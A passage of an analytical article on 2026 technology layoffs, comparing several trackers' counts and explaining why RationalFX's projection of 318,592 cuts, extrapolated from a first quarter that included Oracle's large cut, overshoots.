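Job cuts in enterprise software were spread more widely. The sector's largest employers were Cisco, which cut 4,000 jobs; Amdocs, which makes billing software for telecoms companies and cut 2,900; and Autodesk, which cut 1,000. But Cisco is best known for network equipment, and much enterprise software is also rented over the internet. If TradingPlatforms had combined enterprise software and cloud, the resulting sector would have had 50,800 cuts, or 31% of the total.

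### The quieter second half

Layoffs slowed sharply after May. TradingPlatforms described June and July as unusually quiet, and its worldwide total grew by about 15,000 between 26 June and early August. That is roughly 350 layoffs a day, compared with about 840 a day in the first half of the year.

October was quieter still. *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Indian business channel NDTV Profit counted just over 5,000 affected technology jobs that month. Netflix planned to cut about 1,000 jobs, and Reuters estimated about 1,100 cuts at eBay, which had already announced 800 in February. HubSpot, a marketing-software company, planned to cut nearly 660. Reuters also reported that Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 office jobs in its shops division and up to 250 jobs in its devices and services division. All of these rounds were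 smaller than the smallest entry in RationalFX's top ten for the first quarter, which was 1,500 jobs.

Challenger counted 6,949 technology job cuts in November, 44% fewer than a year earlier. The sector's total for the first eleven months of 2026 was 178,450, up 16% from 153,536 in the same period of 2025 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). At the end of May the total had been up 66%, so technology employers announced about 30% fewer cuts from June to November than in the same months of 2025.

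Even so, Challenger had already counted more tech cuts in 2026 than in either of the two previous full years. The sector had about 154,000 cuts in 2025 and nearly 134,000 in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). The business-data company Crunchbase also counted more American layoffs, with 94,046 from January to August, 16.8% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes.

Layoffs.fyi also shows a worse year than 2025. By 6 August it had counted 125,759 layoffs, more than in all of 2025.

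Whether 2026 turns out worse than 2025 may depend on the tracker, because TrueUp's count may not reach its 2025 total. By 23 October it had counted 196,349 people affected, TechRepublic reported, compared with about 246,000 in 2025. To match that, companies would have to announce about 720 cuts a day for the rest of the year. The average so far had been about 660, and recent months had been much slower.

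### The projection of 318,592

RationalFX projected 318,592 cuts for the year by extending the first quarter's daily rate, but it hasn't published a later total to compare with that projection. The nearest substitute is TrueUp's list, which generally has higher totals than RationalFX's. For TrueUp's total to reach 318,592, companies would have had to announce another 122,000 cuts between 23 October and the end of December, or almost 1,800 a day. The October and November figures show no such pace. At the pace since mid-May, TrueUp's total would end the year at about 222,000.

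The main problem with the projection was that it extrapolated Oracle's 25,254 layoffs to about 102,000, as if Oracle or companies like it would repeat the year's largest layoff every three months. One company's layoffs are weak evidence of what other companies will do in the autumn. In early March, before Oracle's layoffs, the projection was almost 54,000 lower, according to The Manila Times.

A simple improvement is to count the largest layoffs once and extend only the rest.

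| Method | Projected cuts in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend everything, as RationalFX did | 318,592 |
| Count Oracle once, extend the rest | about 241,000 |
| Count Oracle and Amazon once, extend the rest | about 193,000 |

The last of these is probably too low. Other large layoffs followed, including those at Meta and Cognizant, and TradingPlatforms' very similar list had already reached 163,427 by early August. If it kept growing at its summer pace, that list would reach about 215,000 by the end of the year, between the two adjusted projections. A forecaster in April couldn't have known which companies would make large cuts next, but could reasonably have expected some, though smaller than Oracle's.

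Even when it includes no huge layoff, the first quarter can be a poor guide to the rest of the year. The next table applies RationalFX's method to Layoffs.fyi's first-quarter figures from earlier years and compares the results with the annual totals from Salesforce Ben.

| Year | Projection from the first quarter | Actual total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 680,011 | 264,320 | +157% |
| 2024 | 230,335 | 152,922 | +51% |
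| 2025 | 121,038 | 124,201 | −3% |

The method worked only in 2025, when the year began quietly. In 2023 and 2024 companies made a disproportionate share of the year's cuts early, 63% and 37% respectively. Salesforce Ben suggests one reason is that a company that cuts jobs in January or February, just after settling its budget, gets nearly a full year of savings. Three years are too few to establish a seasonal pattern, but after an unusually bad first quarter in 2026, forecasters had good reason to expect layoffs to slow.

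Salesforce Ben's lower forecast did no better. It expected Layoffs.fyi's total for 2026 to end between 120,000 and 155,000, but the total had already passed 120,000 by early August. IBTimes UK then projected close to 210,000 by extending the average daily rate up to 6 August through the rest of the year. This repeats RationalFX's mistake over a longer period, and the average still includes Oracle's 30,000 layoffs.

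TradingPlatforms also kept using the daily rate to project the year's total. It projected 301,471 cuts in early April, 298,701 after Meta's announcement and 306,193 in late June. In August it said only that the year was on track to pass the 246,000 cuts of 2025. The same calculation in August would have given about 272,000, more than 30,000 below the June projection, because layoffs had slowed over the summer.
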